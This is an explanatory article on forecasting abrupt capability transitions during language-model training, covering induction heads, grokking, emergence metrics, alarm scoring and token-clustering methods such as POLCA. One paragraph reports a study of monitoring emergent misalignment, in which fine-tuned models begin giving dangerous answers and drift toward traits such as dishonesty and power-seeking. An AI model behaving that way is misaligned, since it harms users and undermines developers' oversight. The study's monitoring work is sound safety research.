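# Forecasting capability transitions that no one has specified in advance

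## What is a capability transition, and why do most warning signs require knowing which one to look for?

A capability transition is a relatively abrupt change, during a neural network's training, in what the network can do or how it does it. Language models, which are networks trained to predict text, gain many abilities gradually, but others appear within a small part of the training run after a long stretch of almost no improvement. Researchers also call these transitions "emergence", "phase changes" or "phase transitions", terms that *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) uses interchangeably.

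The best-known use of "emergence" concerns model size rather than time. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the most-cited paper on emergence in that sense was published in 2022 by researchers then mainly at Google. They defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, whereas a transition happens within a single training run. The two are connected, since Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* that larger models acquire the same abilities at earlier steps on average. But predicting what next year's larger model will do is a different problem from predicting what the current one will do after another thousand steps.

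### Steps, checkpoints and two kinds of loss

Training consists of many small steps. In each step, the model predicts a batch of text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and an algorithm adjusts the weights, the numbers that determine the model's behaviour, so that it would predict the same text slightly better. Developers periodically save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. Most knowledge about transitions comes from going back and taking measurements on each checkpoint.

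Much of this work uses Pythia, a family of openly published models. Each Pythia model has 154 checkpoints: one from before training, one at every power of two from step 1 to step 512, and one every 1,000 steps from step 1,000 to step 143,000. A change that takes 300 steps in the middle of the run therefore shows up only as a difference between two neighbouring checkpoints.

Per-token loss is the model's error on one particular token. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

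ℓᵢ = −ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

A language model's loss on a token is zero if it gave the correct token a probability of one, 0.69 nats if it gave it one half, and 4.6 nats if it gave it one in a hundred. Developers usually watch the average loss over a great many tokens, which tends to fall smoothly. An ability that affects only a few tokens can hardly change this average. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, remarked that the emergence of arithmetic would be "microscopic" on the loss curve.

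### Induction heads

The formation of induction heads is among the best understood transitions, and it is large enough to see even on the average loss. Olsson and colleagues followed it through 34 transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Transformers contain attention heads, components that assign weights to the earlier tokens in a text and bring in information from those with the largest weights. An induction head continues repeated sequences. If A was followed by B earlier in the text and A has just appeared again, the head attends to the earlier B and raises the probability that B comes next. It does this whatever A and B are, so it does not rely on memorised word pairs.

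Olsson and colleagues examined the effect on single tokens in the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*. "The Dursleys" recurs there and takes up four tokens. When induction heads form, the loss on the last token ("leys") drops sharply. The loss on the first "Mrs Potter" rises, because "Dursley" followed both earlier instances of "Mrs" and the model now gives it too much probability.

In models with at least two layers, the change came between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, perhaps 1 or 2 per cent of the way through for a large model. Olsson and colleagues measured it by comparing the loss on the 50th and 500th tokens of a passage, which shows how much the model gains from extra context. The gain rose from below 0.15 nats before this window to about 0.4 nats after it, then stayed at that level. Removing the induction heads from small models removed much of the gain, so the causal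 link is firm there, but the evidence for large models was mostly correlational.

An induction head depends on a head in an earlier layer, called the previous-token head, which copies into each position some information about the token just before it. Without that copying, the position that holds B would carry information about B but not about the A before it, so an induction head looking for "whatever came after A" would have nothing to match. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) describes the idealised circuit as one head of each kind, and notes that in practice several of each can cooperate.

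The induction head depends on the previous-token head, so we might expect the previous-token head to form first, and anyone who knows the circuit can check. Howe (2026) did so on public checkpoints in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*. The induction score there is the attention from tokens in a repeated random sequence to the tokens that followed them the first time. The previous-token score is the attention from tokens to their immediate predecessors. In the Pythia models at 1.07 billion training tokens, the previous-token score had already reached 0.37, about ten times its baseline, while the induction score was 0.019. At the next stage the induction score was 0.93. OLMo-2, a model from a different developer, had a previous-token score of 0.22 at 1 billion tokens and no copying ability. Howe then uses this pattern to make forecasts with measured error rates.

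This sign is less dependable than it looks from those numbers. Howe also built an artificial language in which knowing the previous token is useful in itself, and previous-token heads formed there even in models that could never develop induction. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) analysed a simplified two-layer transformer and proved, under simplifying assumptions, that previous-token attention is the last of the mechanism's three parts to strengthen. An untrained first layer spreads its attention over all the earlier tokens, so it already passes on a little information about the preceding one, which is enough for the later layer to start learning. The order in which the parts develop therefore depends on the setting, even for a circuit this well understood.

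### What a forecaster has to name beforehand

Watching previous-token heads makes sense only for someone who is already looking for induction. The other usual ways of predicting a transition also require knowing which transition to look for, though at different points in the method.

The simplest way to forecast a capability is to plot a benchmark score and extend the curve. This requires a benchmark for a specific task, and there is no trend to extend while scores are still at chance level. Past forecasts have a mixed record. CSET recounts that in forecasting competitions run by Jacob Steinhardt of UC Berkeley, the predictions made in 2021 were far too low for some of the following year's results, while those made in 2022 were much better. Baherwani and colleagues later studied Pythia models of five sizes, with ten random starting points for each size. They found that the same ability appeared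 at different training steps from one run to the next and never appeared in some of the smaller models, so a curve from one run is only a rough guide even to a repeat of that run.

A mechanistic progress measure is a number that tracks how far a particular circuit has formed. *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) traces the idea to 2022 research on sparse parities, where a network must learn whether a few chosen bits contain an odd number of ones. The classic example is *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, by Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023). In grokking, a model fits its training data early but generalises to new data only much later. The researchers analysed small transformers that had grokked modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock) and found that the networks convert it into rotation about a circle. They built measures from that finding,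 which showed the circuit growing steadily during the long plateau before test performance improved.

That is advance notice, but researchers could recognise it only in hindsight, because they needed the finished network first. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, reports that researchers typically analyse the completed mechanism, then go back to earlier checkpoints. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) uses a measure called "induction strength", which is a head's attention to the right label minus its attention to the wrong one. This measure also depends on knowing the mechanism, since nobody would compute that difference without the circuit in mind.

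More recent work on induction heads does not even need to watch the circuit during the run. Aoyama and colleagues predicted the step at which the heads form from the training settings alone:

U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

Here U is the number of steps, B the number of sequences in a batch and C the number of tokens in each sequence. With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 2,800 steps. Predicted and observed times, counted in training tokens, correlated at 0.986 across models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters. The fit is impressive, but the formula applies only to induction heads, because Aoyama and colleagues obtained the constants from runs in which they had already located those heads.

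Fine-tuning can help predict abilities that current models lack altogether. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of a target task. The ability then appeared in weaker models than it otherwise would, and using more examples made it appear in weaker models still. They fitted a curve to this shift and extended it back to only a handful of examples to predict the average loss at which the ability would appear without fine-tuning. They tested the method on four benchmarks, and in some cases the prediction held for models trained with up to four times the compute. The method needs a training set for the target task, so it can't predict an ability that nobody has named.

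Proxy tasks are stand-ins on which early models already get informative scores. *Predictable Emergent Abilities of LLMs* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2024) used them to predict tool use, a model's skill at calling outside programs. The current version, *Predicting Emergent Tool Use in LLMs Before It Emerges* (2026), starts from 42 benchmarks and weights them by how closely their scores track tool-use scores across existing models and by how stable they are between training runs. It ranks models by their eventual skill at tool use but doesn't predict when that skill will appear. Because the weights are based on tool-use scores, the method can't be applied until a benchmark for the target skill exists.

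### Are the jumps produced by the scoring?

All of this assumes that there are abrupt changes to predict. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the reported jumps were not changes in the models. Their abstract, quoted in *Emergence* (2025), attributes the jumps to "the researcher's choice of metric". For example, if a model doing three-digit addition gets each digit right half the time, independently, it gets the whole answer right one time in eight. At 90 per cent per digit, it succeeds 73 per cent of the time. Giving no credit for nearly correct answers therefore makes steady improvement look like a late rise, and a strict threshold makes the effect starker. In a simple example from *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a hidden score z = a log s + b rises smoothly with scale s, but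 the benchmark reports 1 when z exceeds some threshold and 0 otherwise, so the reported figure jumps from 0 to 1.

Discontinuous metrics explain some apparent jumps in capability, but not all. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored two multiple-choice benchmarks with continuous metrics, such as the probability of the correct choice, and the tipping point remained. Snell and colleagues saw the same on two benchmarks. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), adds modular arithmetic and some translation tasks to these cases. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), addition models that differed only in their random seed still fell into separate clusters under a continuous error score.

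Baherwani and colleagues found that, within single runs, the probability of the correct token stays very small and then leaps between two neighbouring checkpoints. Plotting probability can be misleading, because a steady climb in its logarithm from −10 to 0 also looks like a late leap. Their other experiment is better evidence that the leap goes with a definite change inside the model. They copied the attention patterns of a few heads from just after the leap into the checkpoint just before it, and this recovered most of the missing performance. The objection about scale has little force for induction, because Howe measured copying in nats, which is already a logarithmic scale, and the advantage on repeated text went from 0.022 to 9.7 between one stage and the next.

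Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, tested the dispute under controlled conditions, using six small transformers, eight algorithmic tasks and both kinds of score at every checkpoint. Log-probability crossed the midpoint between its initial and final values 3 to 15 times earlier in training than accuracy crossed 50 per cent. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo were right that the smooth measure moves first. But when log-probability crossed its midpoint, accuracy was typically between 0 and 15 per cent, so the models could not yet do the tasks. Some of the early gain may also reflect very little learning. Billa's models choose among 41 characters, and a model that has learned only that the next character is a digit has covered nearly 40 per cent of the distance, in log-probability, from blind guessing to certainty.

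A smooth metric can be a useful early sign, but only of a capability that someone has already thought to test for. Computing the log-probability of the right answer, for example, requires a test question with a known answer. CSET points out that researchers devised the smooth metrics after they had seen the jumps, and that nobody can predict capabilities "we didn't think to measure".

### Three things that can be unknown

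Before a transition, an observer may not know whether a change is coming, when it will come, or what it will consist of, and can know one of these without knowing the others. The formula of Aoyama and colleagues predicts when a change will occur, given what the change is. Snell and colleagues also start from a known task, and ask both whether the ability will appear and when.

RankMe, a measure of how many directions a model's internal representations use, can show that some reorganisation is under way but, as Billa says, not what kind of circuit the model is learning. Billa still computed it on prompts from chosen tasks. An unspecified transition, one whose skill and mechanism nobody has chosen to track beforehand, is harder to forecast. Any warning of it has to come from a task-agnostic signal, which developers can measure without picking a skill or mechanism first. Such a signal might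 show that something will change within the next few thousand steps, but developers might not know what until afterwards. That would be much less information than Howe can offer about induction heads, but developers would at least know when to save more checkpoints and test more widely.

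## What would count as a successful forecast of an unspecified change?

A warning is useful only if it comes before the change, and much of the published evidence on warning signs doesn't show whether the warning would have come in time. Researchers can find a change after training has finished (retrospective detection), notice it while it is happening (live detection) or announce it beforehand (a forecast). All three can start from the same curve, but they differ in how much of it researchers had seen at the time.

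### Finding, noticing and announcing

Retrospective detection is the easiest, because the later data are already there. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), a study of how language models acquire syntax, locates a breakthrough in a score f with this formula:

break(f, Δ) = arg max over t of [f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

The first bracket is the rise over the Δ steps after t and the second is the rise over the Δ steps before it, so the formula picks the step where the curve bends upwards most sharply. With Δ set to 5,000, nobody can evaluate the formula at step 50,000 until step 55,000, and even then the sharpest bend of the run may come later. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, use the same formula to date changes that the average loss hides. Their method is also retrospective in other ways, because it uses every checkpoint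 to choose directions in weight space and groups examples by their complete loss histories.

Dating a change in hindsight is a sound way to learn what happened, but the date can be mistaken for a warning. *The Ignition Index* (2026) tracks an index, computed from tests of what a model's layers encode, across 19 Pythia checkpoints. Given all 19 values, an algorithm placed a change in Pythia-410M at step 256, well before induction heads form at around step 2,000. But the algorithm needs at least three checkpoints in each segment, so with this spacing it could not have reported the change before step 1,000. It found no change in Pythia-1.4B, which also forms induction heads.

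*Online change point detection under heavy-tailedness and contamination* (2026) distinguishes offline methods, which analyse a fixed dataset covering the whole period, from online methods, which process data as they arrive and try to declare a change quickly without too many false alarms. *Adaptive online kernel changepoint detection* (2026) gives the two usual scores for an online method: the average time to a false alarm when nothing changes, and the average delay in detecting a real change. Under these definitions, an alarm before the change is always a false alarm. An online method can therefore help forecast a transition only by detecting a precursor as it happens. The forecast also requires grounds for believing that a transition will follow, which are hard to establish when nobody knows which transition it would be.

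Detecting a change as it happens can be valuable even without advance notice. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) studies models that begin to give dangerous answers on many subjects after fine-tuning on a narrow one, such as harmful medical advice. Every ten steps, the researchers measured how far a model's internal activity had moved along seven directions associated with traits such as honesty and power-seeking. On datasets they had not used for calibration, the monitor missed 1.8 per cent of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 2.0 per cent of safe ones. In 20 of the 24 runs that became dangerous, the alarm came at or before the first dangerous checkpoint. Because this count includes alarms at that checkpoint, it measures timely detection, not advance notice. The monitor estimates only the model's current misalignment.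 It uses little compute and can help developers decide when to run more demanding tests, but it isn't task-agnostic, because the researchers chose the traits.

Task-agnostic signals have been unreliable even for detecting changes as they happen. In *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder*, Kakati (2026) trained image encoders without labels on synthetic pictures generated from three known factors, then measured how well a simple readout recovered those factors at each checkpoint. In nine of ten runs at the default settings, recovery fell abruptly and stayed down. Kakati then applied three standard online detection methods to eleven label-free signals. The best combination of method and signal, chosen afterwards, raised an alarm within ten epochs of the onset in 9 of 26 declines, but it also raised alarms in some runs without a decline. Most of the signals kept improving while the encoder got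 worse. One variant flagged most declines, but Kakati had computed it by mistake, and it required knowing which factors had generated the images.

### Scoring an alarm

Howe sets out definitions that work well for a named ability. The forecaster sees only the log up to the present and may raise one alarm. The event is the first step at which the ability passes a fixed criterion, and the lead time is the event step minus the alarm step. A run with an event but no alarm is a miss. A negative run is one in which the ability never appears, and the false-alarm rate is the share of negative runs with an alarm. The criterion has to be absolute. Howe first tried "half of the run's own maximum" but dropped it after a late outlier distorted the result. That rule also could not have been applied during training.

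None of these figures is informative on its own. In *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026) trained small transformers on modular addition and tracked the probabilities the models gave to correct answers. Their signal was how badly a simple linear model reproduced the recent movement of those probabilities. An alarm fired when this error exceeded some multiple of its baseline in the same run. The test set had 5 runs that grokked and 12 that did not.

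| Alarm rule | Grokking runs caught | Other runs that alarmed | Median lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times baseline | 5 of 5 | 11 of 12 | 1,774 steps |
| 10 times baseline, twice in a row | 4 of 5 | 6 of 12 | 1,068 steps |
| 20 times baseline | 2 of 5 | 3 of 12 | not reported |

The loosest rule flags every grokking run and gives the longest lead, but it is nearly useless because it fires almost everywhere. The median lead of 1,068 steps in the middle row excludes one late alarm; including it lowers the median to 574. The middle rule never fired on another set of random seeds. Ecologists face the same trade-off when they look for signs that a lake or a reef is about to collapse. In simulations, *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) found that detectors set to catch 90 per cent of transitions had false-alarm rates of about half.

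The choice of runs also matters. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, simulated systems that had collapsed purely by chance, and common warning statistics still gave an elevated rate of false positives. Selecting runs because they ended in a transition had biased the sample. Examining a signal only in the period before a famous transition risks the same bias.

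An alarm can also come long before a transition without indicating when the transition will happen. Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, measures how much the order of training steps matters by taking a step on batch A and then one on batch B, repeating them in the opposite order from the same starting point, and comparing the resulting weights. Xu describes this "commutator defect" as one of the first task-agnostic warnings of grokking, with up to 97 per cent of the time to grokking left when the alarm sounds. On SCAN, a task of turning short commands into sequences of actions, the alarm came between steps 700 and 3,000, while grokking came anywhere from step 1,700 to step 115,000. In two runs with the same learning rate, the alarm came at step 1,500, but one run grokked at step 4,000 and the other at step 16,000. A fixed alarm at step 1,500, set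 without looking at the model, would have preceded grokking in all 12 runs that grokked, while the defect alarm did so in 11.

Xu also reports no false positives among six control runs, but that count means only that no control grokked, and some may still have triggered the alarm. The alarm requires the measure to rise tenfold and exceed an absolute minimum. In Xu's earlier work on modular arithmetic, the measure grew 30- to 50-fold in runs that never grokked, so some of the six controls may well have met both conditions.

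### When almost any alarm comes true

An unspecified target adds a difficulty of its own. Suppose that transitions occur at random, on average once every m steps. The probability that at least one follows a randomly timed alarm within w steps is

P = 1 − e^(−w/m)

If transitions occur once every 2,000 steps on average, a randomly timed alarm with a 1,000-step window has a probability of 1 − e^(−0.5), or about 39 per cent, of being correct. If they occur once every 200 steps, the probability is 1 − e^(−5), or about 99 per cent. In the first case, four correct alarms in a row are enough to bring the probability that random alarms would do as well below 5 per cent. The second case requires 444, but a full Pythia run of 143,000 steps has room for only 143 separate windows of that length. At that rate of transitions, an alarm for "some change" could be correct every time in a full run and still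 be indistinguishable from a random one.

A shorter window lowers the chance rate. If changes come every 200 steps, a window of 100 steps brings it back to 39 per cent, but then the warning comes at most 100 steps before the change, a tenth of the gap between most Pythia checkpoints. Nobody knows how often changes actually come, and the answer depends on how small a change one counts. Kangaslahti and colleagues argue that breakthroughs "occur frequently throughout training" beneath the smooth average loss. If they are right, the second case is closer to the truth.

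Seismologists face this problem too. The US Geological Survey's page *Can you predict earthquakes* says a prediction must define time, location and magnitude. One of its examples of an uninformative prediction is a magnitude-4 earthquake somewhere in the United States within 30 days. Luen and Stark (2008), in *Testing earthquake predictions*, also consider v, the share of the studied space and time that the alarms cover. An alarm that covers everything (v = 1) catches every earthquake but is worthless. For a training run, v would be the share of steps under alarm. Alarms placed at random over a fifth of the run would catch about a fifth of the transitions, so a useful signal with the same coverage has to catch more.

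Even that is easy to achieve. Luen and Stark tested a crude rule that, after any earthquake of magnitude 5.5 or more, predicts another at least as large within 21 days and 50 kilometres. It predicted about 5 per cent of the earthquakes in a five-year catalogue. In a standard test that shuffled the earthquakes' times, the probability of doing so well by chance was below one in a thousand. The rule works only because earthquakes cluster. Transitions may cluster too, since some abilities build on others, and the random model above doesn't account for this. So Luen and Stark recommend comparing predictions with a simple automatic rule. In training, the rule could be to expect another transition whenever one has just happened, or to use a fixed alarm step like the one that does so well on Xu's runs.

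### How much must someone specify?

The natural remedy is to count only changes above a certain size. A scoring rule might count any group of tokens that makes up at least 0.1% of the text and whose loss falls by at least 0.5 nats within 1,000 steps. This rule doesn't specify a skill or mechanism, but someone still has to choose the text, and a change that doesn't affect the loss on that text won't count. Size in nats also doesn't measure importance. The smallest change that meets this rule lowers the average loss by 0.0005 nats, and it could be a better grasp of French spelling or an early ability to break into computers. Ranking changes by their consequences requires a list of the consequences that matter, and that list partly specifies the change in advance.

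The judge of a forecast needs to know what changed, but the forecaster does not. Kakati's label-free signals did not use the three factors, but Kakati knew them and could identify when each decline began. Two teams could test any task-agnostic signal in the same way. One would set the alarm rule in advance, and the other would score it against transitions that the first team had not chosen or seen.

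### The missing negative runs

False alarms are the harder part to assess. For a named ability, researchers can create runs in which it never forms, as Howe did by removing all repetition from the training text so that induction had nothing to learn from. No comparable method produces a run in which nothing forms. A model that cannot develop induction heads still learns other things, and an alarm in such a run might be correct about one of them. Freezing the weights would prevent every transition, but it would also hold every signal constant, so the absence of alarms would not show that a forecasting method avoids false ones. Changepoint theory defines the average time to a false alarm over a period in which the data follow one unchanging distribution, and a network in training has no such period.

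Even for a named ability, "never appears" can mean only that training stopped too soon. Wang and colleagues ended their runs at 6,000 steps, but some runs without weight decay (a pressure towards small weights) generalise after more than 500,000. If such a run stops at 6,000 steps, an alarm in it counts as false, although it could be a correct warning given very early. Howe puts these runs in a separate class, "budget-censored". When the change is unspecified, every apparent false alarm raises a similar doubt. The alarm may be wrong, or the change may be one that nobody has found yet. Testing more skills can't determine which, because there is always another skill to test.

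Counting false alarms per unit of time avoids the need for separate negative runs. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) checks every 30 minutes whether the conditions for an alert hold, counts a false alarm if no new icing begins within a stated horizon, and reports the total per weather station per day. Developers could likewise treat an alarm as false if no sufficiently large change follows it, and count false alarms per 10,000 training steps. But icing is a single, well-defined event, whereas the count for a training run would be only as good as the catalogue of changes used to check the alarms.

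Runs where induction is blocked from forming still allow a narrower check. If an alarm that regularly precedes induction also goes off at the same point in blocked runs, the approach of induction did not cause it. Developers of the largest models can't easily do even this check because, as Howe points out, they have one run and no blocked copies of it.

### Requirements for a forecast

A task-agnostic signal would have to meet five requirements to count as a forecast of an unspecified transition:

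1. It uses only the past. Thresholds, baselines and groupings of tokens must all come from earlier runs or from checkpoints up to the moment of the alarm.
2. It beats chance at the base rate. Its alarms must catch a larger share of transitions than the share of training they cover, and must do better than a simple rule such as a fixed alarm step.
3. It gives useful lead. Developers need enough time to save checkpoints and run tests, and a window narrow enough to plan around. Reports of the lead must include misses and late alarms.
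4. It survives a change of training recipe. In Howe's grokking experiments, the monitor that best controlled false alarms lost its advance warning when the training set-up changed. Nghiem and colleagues found that the size of the drift levelled off within ten steps once they fine-tuned all the weights instead of a small add-on, so it no longer tracked how far misalignment had progressed.
5. It carries some information about size or content. Without this, developers cannot tell whether the coming change is worth interrupting a training run for.

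## What does the average loss hide, and can clusters of tokens reveal it?

Developers already record the average loss and can compute it without choosing a skill, which makes it the obvious task-agnostic signal, but learning a single skill barely changes it. Suppose a model learns a skill that affects 0.1 per cent of tokens and cuts their loss by 2 nats. The probability of the right answer on those tokens rises about sevenfold, yet the average loss falls by only 0.001 × 2 = 0.002 nats. If the model learns 500 such skills at different times, the average falls by 1 nat, in 500 drops that are each too small to see. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out, a smooth stretch of the loss curve is therefore no evidence against abrupt changes.

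### The quantization model

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, built a theory on this idea. They wanted to explain why the average loss falls along a smooth power law as models grow, even though particular abilities appear suddenly. They assume that predicting text breaks down into discrete skills and pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta. A model has either learned a quantum or it hasn't, and it learns the most frequently useful ones first. The frequencies follow a power law too, so the k-th most useful skill helps on a share of tokens

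p_k ∝ k^−(α+1)

In the simplest version, each token depends on at most one skill, and learning that skill lowers the token's loss from b to a. After n skills, the average loss exceeds its floor by b − a times the combined frequency of all the skills the model still lacks. Adding up k^−(α+1) from n + 1 onwards gives roughly n^−α / α, so

L_n − L_∞ ∝ n^−α

Here L_n is the average loss after n skills have been learned, and L_∞ is the floor. The result is a smooth power law, even though each skill in the model is learned abruptly.

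If all skills take up the same number of parameters, loss falls as a power of model size with the same exponent α, which is 0.083 for six Pythia models. With an exponent that small, halving the remaining loss takes about 4,200 times as many skills, and the thousandth skill lowers the average loss by only about 1/1,800 as much as the first.

Michaud and colleagues showed that the mechanism works on artificial data. They made 500 puzzles, each of which was to determine whether three particular bits out of 100 contain an odd number of ones, and included some puzzles far more often than others. The loss on each puzzle stayed flat for a while and then dropped. The drops came at different times, and the average loss over all the puzzles fell smoothly.

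The theory also has implications for how often transitions occur, which determines whether an alarm for "some change" can beat chance. If the number of steps needed to learn a skill is inversely proportional to the skill's frequency, the number of skills learned by step S grows as S^(1/(α+1)), which is nearly linear when α is 0.083. At step 100,000 the model would still learn new skills at about 70 per cent of the rate at step 1,000, though each later skill would affect far fewer tokens.

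Timing is the weakest part of the theory, however. On the puzzles, learning time grew more slowly with rarity than predicted, and loss fell with training steps at an exponent of about 0.45 instead of the predicted 0.29. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) also reports that the theory usually underestimates this exponent, and proposes the Domino model, in which the exponents for steps and for model size are equal. For the Pythia runs, the theory overestimates the exponent, predicting 0.077 when the measured values were between 0.037 and 0.06. Such errors would seriously harm a forecast of when the next skill will arrive, but they matter little for explaining why the curve is smooth. Researchers still build on the theory, and *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses the same argument to derive how loss depends jointly on model size and the amount of unique text.

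Michaud and colleagues suggest forecasting a capability by estimating how often it would help predict the training text. This estimate indicates where the skill falls in the order in which a model learns skills, but someone has to name the skill first.

### Do single tokens learn in steps?

The researchers think their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete. They tracked the loss on individual tokens across Pythia models of different sizes. On some tokens the loss dropped at one size, but on most it improved at several. Borrowing terms from genetics, they call a token monogenic if predicting it depends on one skill and polygenic if it depends on many. A smooth loss curve could mean that the token is polygenic or that the learning isn't discrete.

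Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, looked at the question within a training run. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens, recorded the loss on a fixed set of validation tokens at each checkpoint, and fitted an S-shaped curve to each token:

ℓᵢ(t) ≈ cᵢ + Δᵢ [1 − σ(λᵢ(t − τᵢ))]

The function σ rises from 0 to 1, cᵢ is the final loss, Δᵢ is the size of the drop and λᵢ is its sharpness. The learning time τᵢ marks the middle of the drop. After the researchers aligned the tokens by learning time, the drops had almost the same average shape in code, mathematics and ordinary web pages. The slope of the average loss at any moment therefore depends mainly on how many tokens are in the middle of their drop. The loss tends to drop early for common tokens and late for rare tokens, code tokens and tokens that need a long stretch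 of context.

The fitted curves add up almost exactly to the observed average, but this is weak evidence because four adjustable numbers per token could reproduce nearly any smooth average. The raw curves are better evidence because the loss on the same token fell at a similar time and in a similar way in three runs with different random seeds, which noise would not produce. However, the researchers picked these tokens as representative cases, and a fitted curve with one drop can't show how many tokens have losses that fall in two or three drops.

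In a controlled version of the experiment, a small model trained on arithmetic expressions of ten different lengths learned the short ones first. When all lengths were equally common, the average loss fell almost in a straight line instead of along a power law. So the average loss reflects how difficulty is spread through the data, but it doesn't show which skill the model will learn next.

### Grouping tokens by their gradients

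If the average hides the skills, perhaps researchers can recover them by sorting tokens into groups that depend on the same one. Michaud and colleagues proposed a method for this called quanta discovery from gradients. A token's gradient is a list with one entry for each weight, giving the rate at which the loss on that token would change if the weight changed. Two tokens that rely on the same part of the network should have similar gradients. The method has four steps:

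1. Choose 10,000 tokens and compute the gradient of the loss on each.
2. Scale every gradient to length one, so that only its direction counts.
3. Compute the cosine similarity of every pair, which is 1 for gradients that point the same way and 0 for gradients at right angles, and convert it to a similarity based on the angle between them.
4. Apply spectral clustering, an algorithm that treats the similarities as links in a network and divides it into groups with strong links inside and weak links between them.

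The researchers ran this on the smallest Pythia model, which has 19 million parameters outside its embedding layers, and asked for 400 clusters. Many but not all of the clusters made sense. Most contained predictions of one token for one recognisable reason. A few were more abstract, such as one for continuing a numbered sequence, where the correct tokens were all different numbers.

They also compared the sizes of the clusters with the theory, under which size should fall as a power of rank, with an exponent of about −1.08. They measured −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. On the parity puzzles, where they knew the true exponent was −1.4, the same procedure gave about −1.1. The cluster sizes agree loosely with the theory, but this agreement wouldn't distinguish it from many others.

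For early warning, the choice of tokens matters more than any of this. The researchers used only tokens on which the model's loss was already below 0.1 nats, meaning that it gave the right answer a probability above 90 per cent. This was reasonable, because tokens can't be sorted by the mechanism that predicts them before that mechanism exists. But the resulting catalogue covers only skills the model has already learned and leaves out any that are about to form.

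### POLCA: splitting the loss by direction

Kangaslahti and colleagues group tokens by how their loss changed throughout training. The simplest way, clustering the loss curves directly, can fail to separate skills, because a token that needs several skills may improve at several moments, and the model may learn unrelated skills at the same time. Their method, POLCA (Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation), therefore splits each token's loss into parts before clustering. Each part corresponds to one direction in weight space, meaning a particular combination of changes to all the weights.

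The researchers take these directions from the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the loss surface curves. Its top eigenvectors are the directions in which the surface curves most sharply. They compute the top eigenvector at the first checkpoint and store it. At each later checkpoint, they remove everything that lies along the stored directions, compute the top eigenvector of what remains, and add it to the set. The final set, called the basis, contains sharply curved directions from every stage of training, all at right angles to one another.

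Between two checkpoints, the weights move some distance d along a given direction. If g is the slope of one token's loss along that direction, the first-order estimate of the resulting change in the token's loss is g × d. The second-order estimate also allows for the curvature λ:

change ≈ g d + ½ λ d²

With a slope of 0.5, a movement of −0.2 and a curvature of 1, the first term is −0.1 nats and the second is +0.02, so this direction lowers the loss by 0.08 nats. Computing the curvature λ separately for every token would take too much compute, so the researchers approximate it by scaling the average curvature by how much the token's own slope changed compared with the average slope. The first-order version, which omits the curvature term, gives nearly the same clusters.

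Adding up the changes from the start of training gives a "projected loss" curve for each token in each direction. The researchers discard directions in which the average projected loss rose between the first and last checkpoints, because these mostly reflect the weights swinging back and forth. Within each remaining direction, they discard tokens whose projected loss rose and cluster the rest with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense groups of similar curves and leaves outliers unassigned. Because each direction has its own clusters, one token can belong to several groups, one for each skill needed to predict it.

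They date a breakthrough using the previous section's formula for the sharpest bend. A cluster has a "hidden breakthrough" if the average date for its tokens falls after the overall loss has flattened out. This is a weak criterion, because every curve has a sharpest bend, even one that contains only noise. On a falling loss curve, the formula also marks where the drop levels off rather than where it begins. The results therefore need to be compared with a control, which the addition experiment has.

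### Carrying digits and finding grammar

In that experiment, a three-layer transformer with 9 million parameters learned to add three-digit numbers. The researchers knew that each output digit could involve two skills, handling its position (ones, tens and so on) and carrying a 1 from the previous column. They followed 5,000 output tokens through 10,000 training steps, using a basis of 50 directions. The table shows the highest share of carries in any one cluster, and the share of clusters with a hidden breakthrough after step 1,000.

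| Curves used for clustering | Best share of carries | Clusters with hidden breakthroughs |
|---|---|---|
| Plain loss | 0.514 | 0 |
| Change in loss between checkpoints | 0.524 | 0 |
| Loss split by individual weights | 0.792 | 0.019 |
| POLCA, random directions | 0.902 | 0.031 |
| POLCA, basis from checkpoints in shuffled order | 0.856 | 0.304 |
| POLCA, standard basis | 0.973 | 0.355 |

Clusters of plain loss curves separated the digit positions quite well but did not separate out carries at all. Random digits produce a carry a little under half the time, so a carry share of 0.514 is close to that of a random group. The best POLCA cluster consisted almost entirely of carries.

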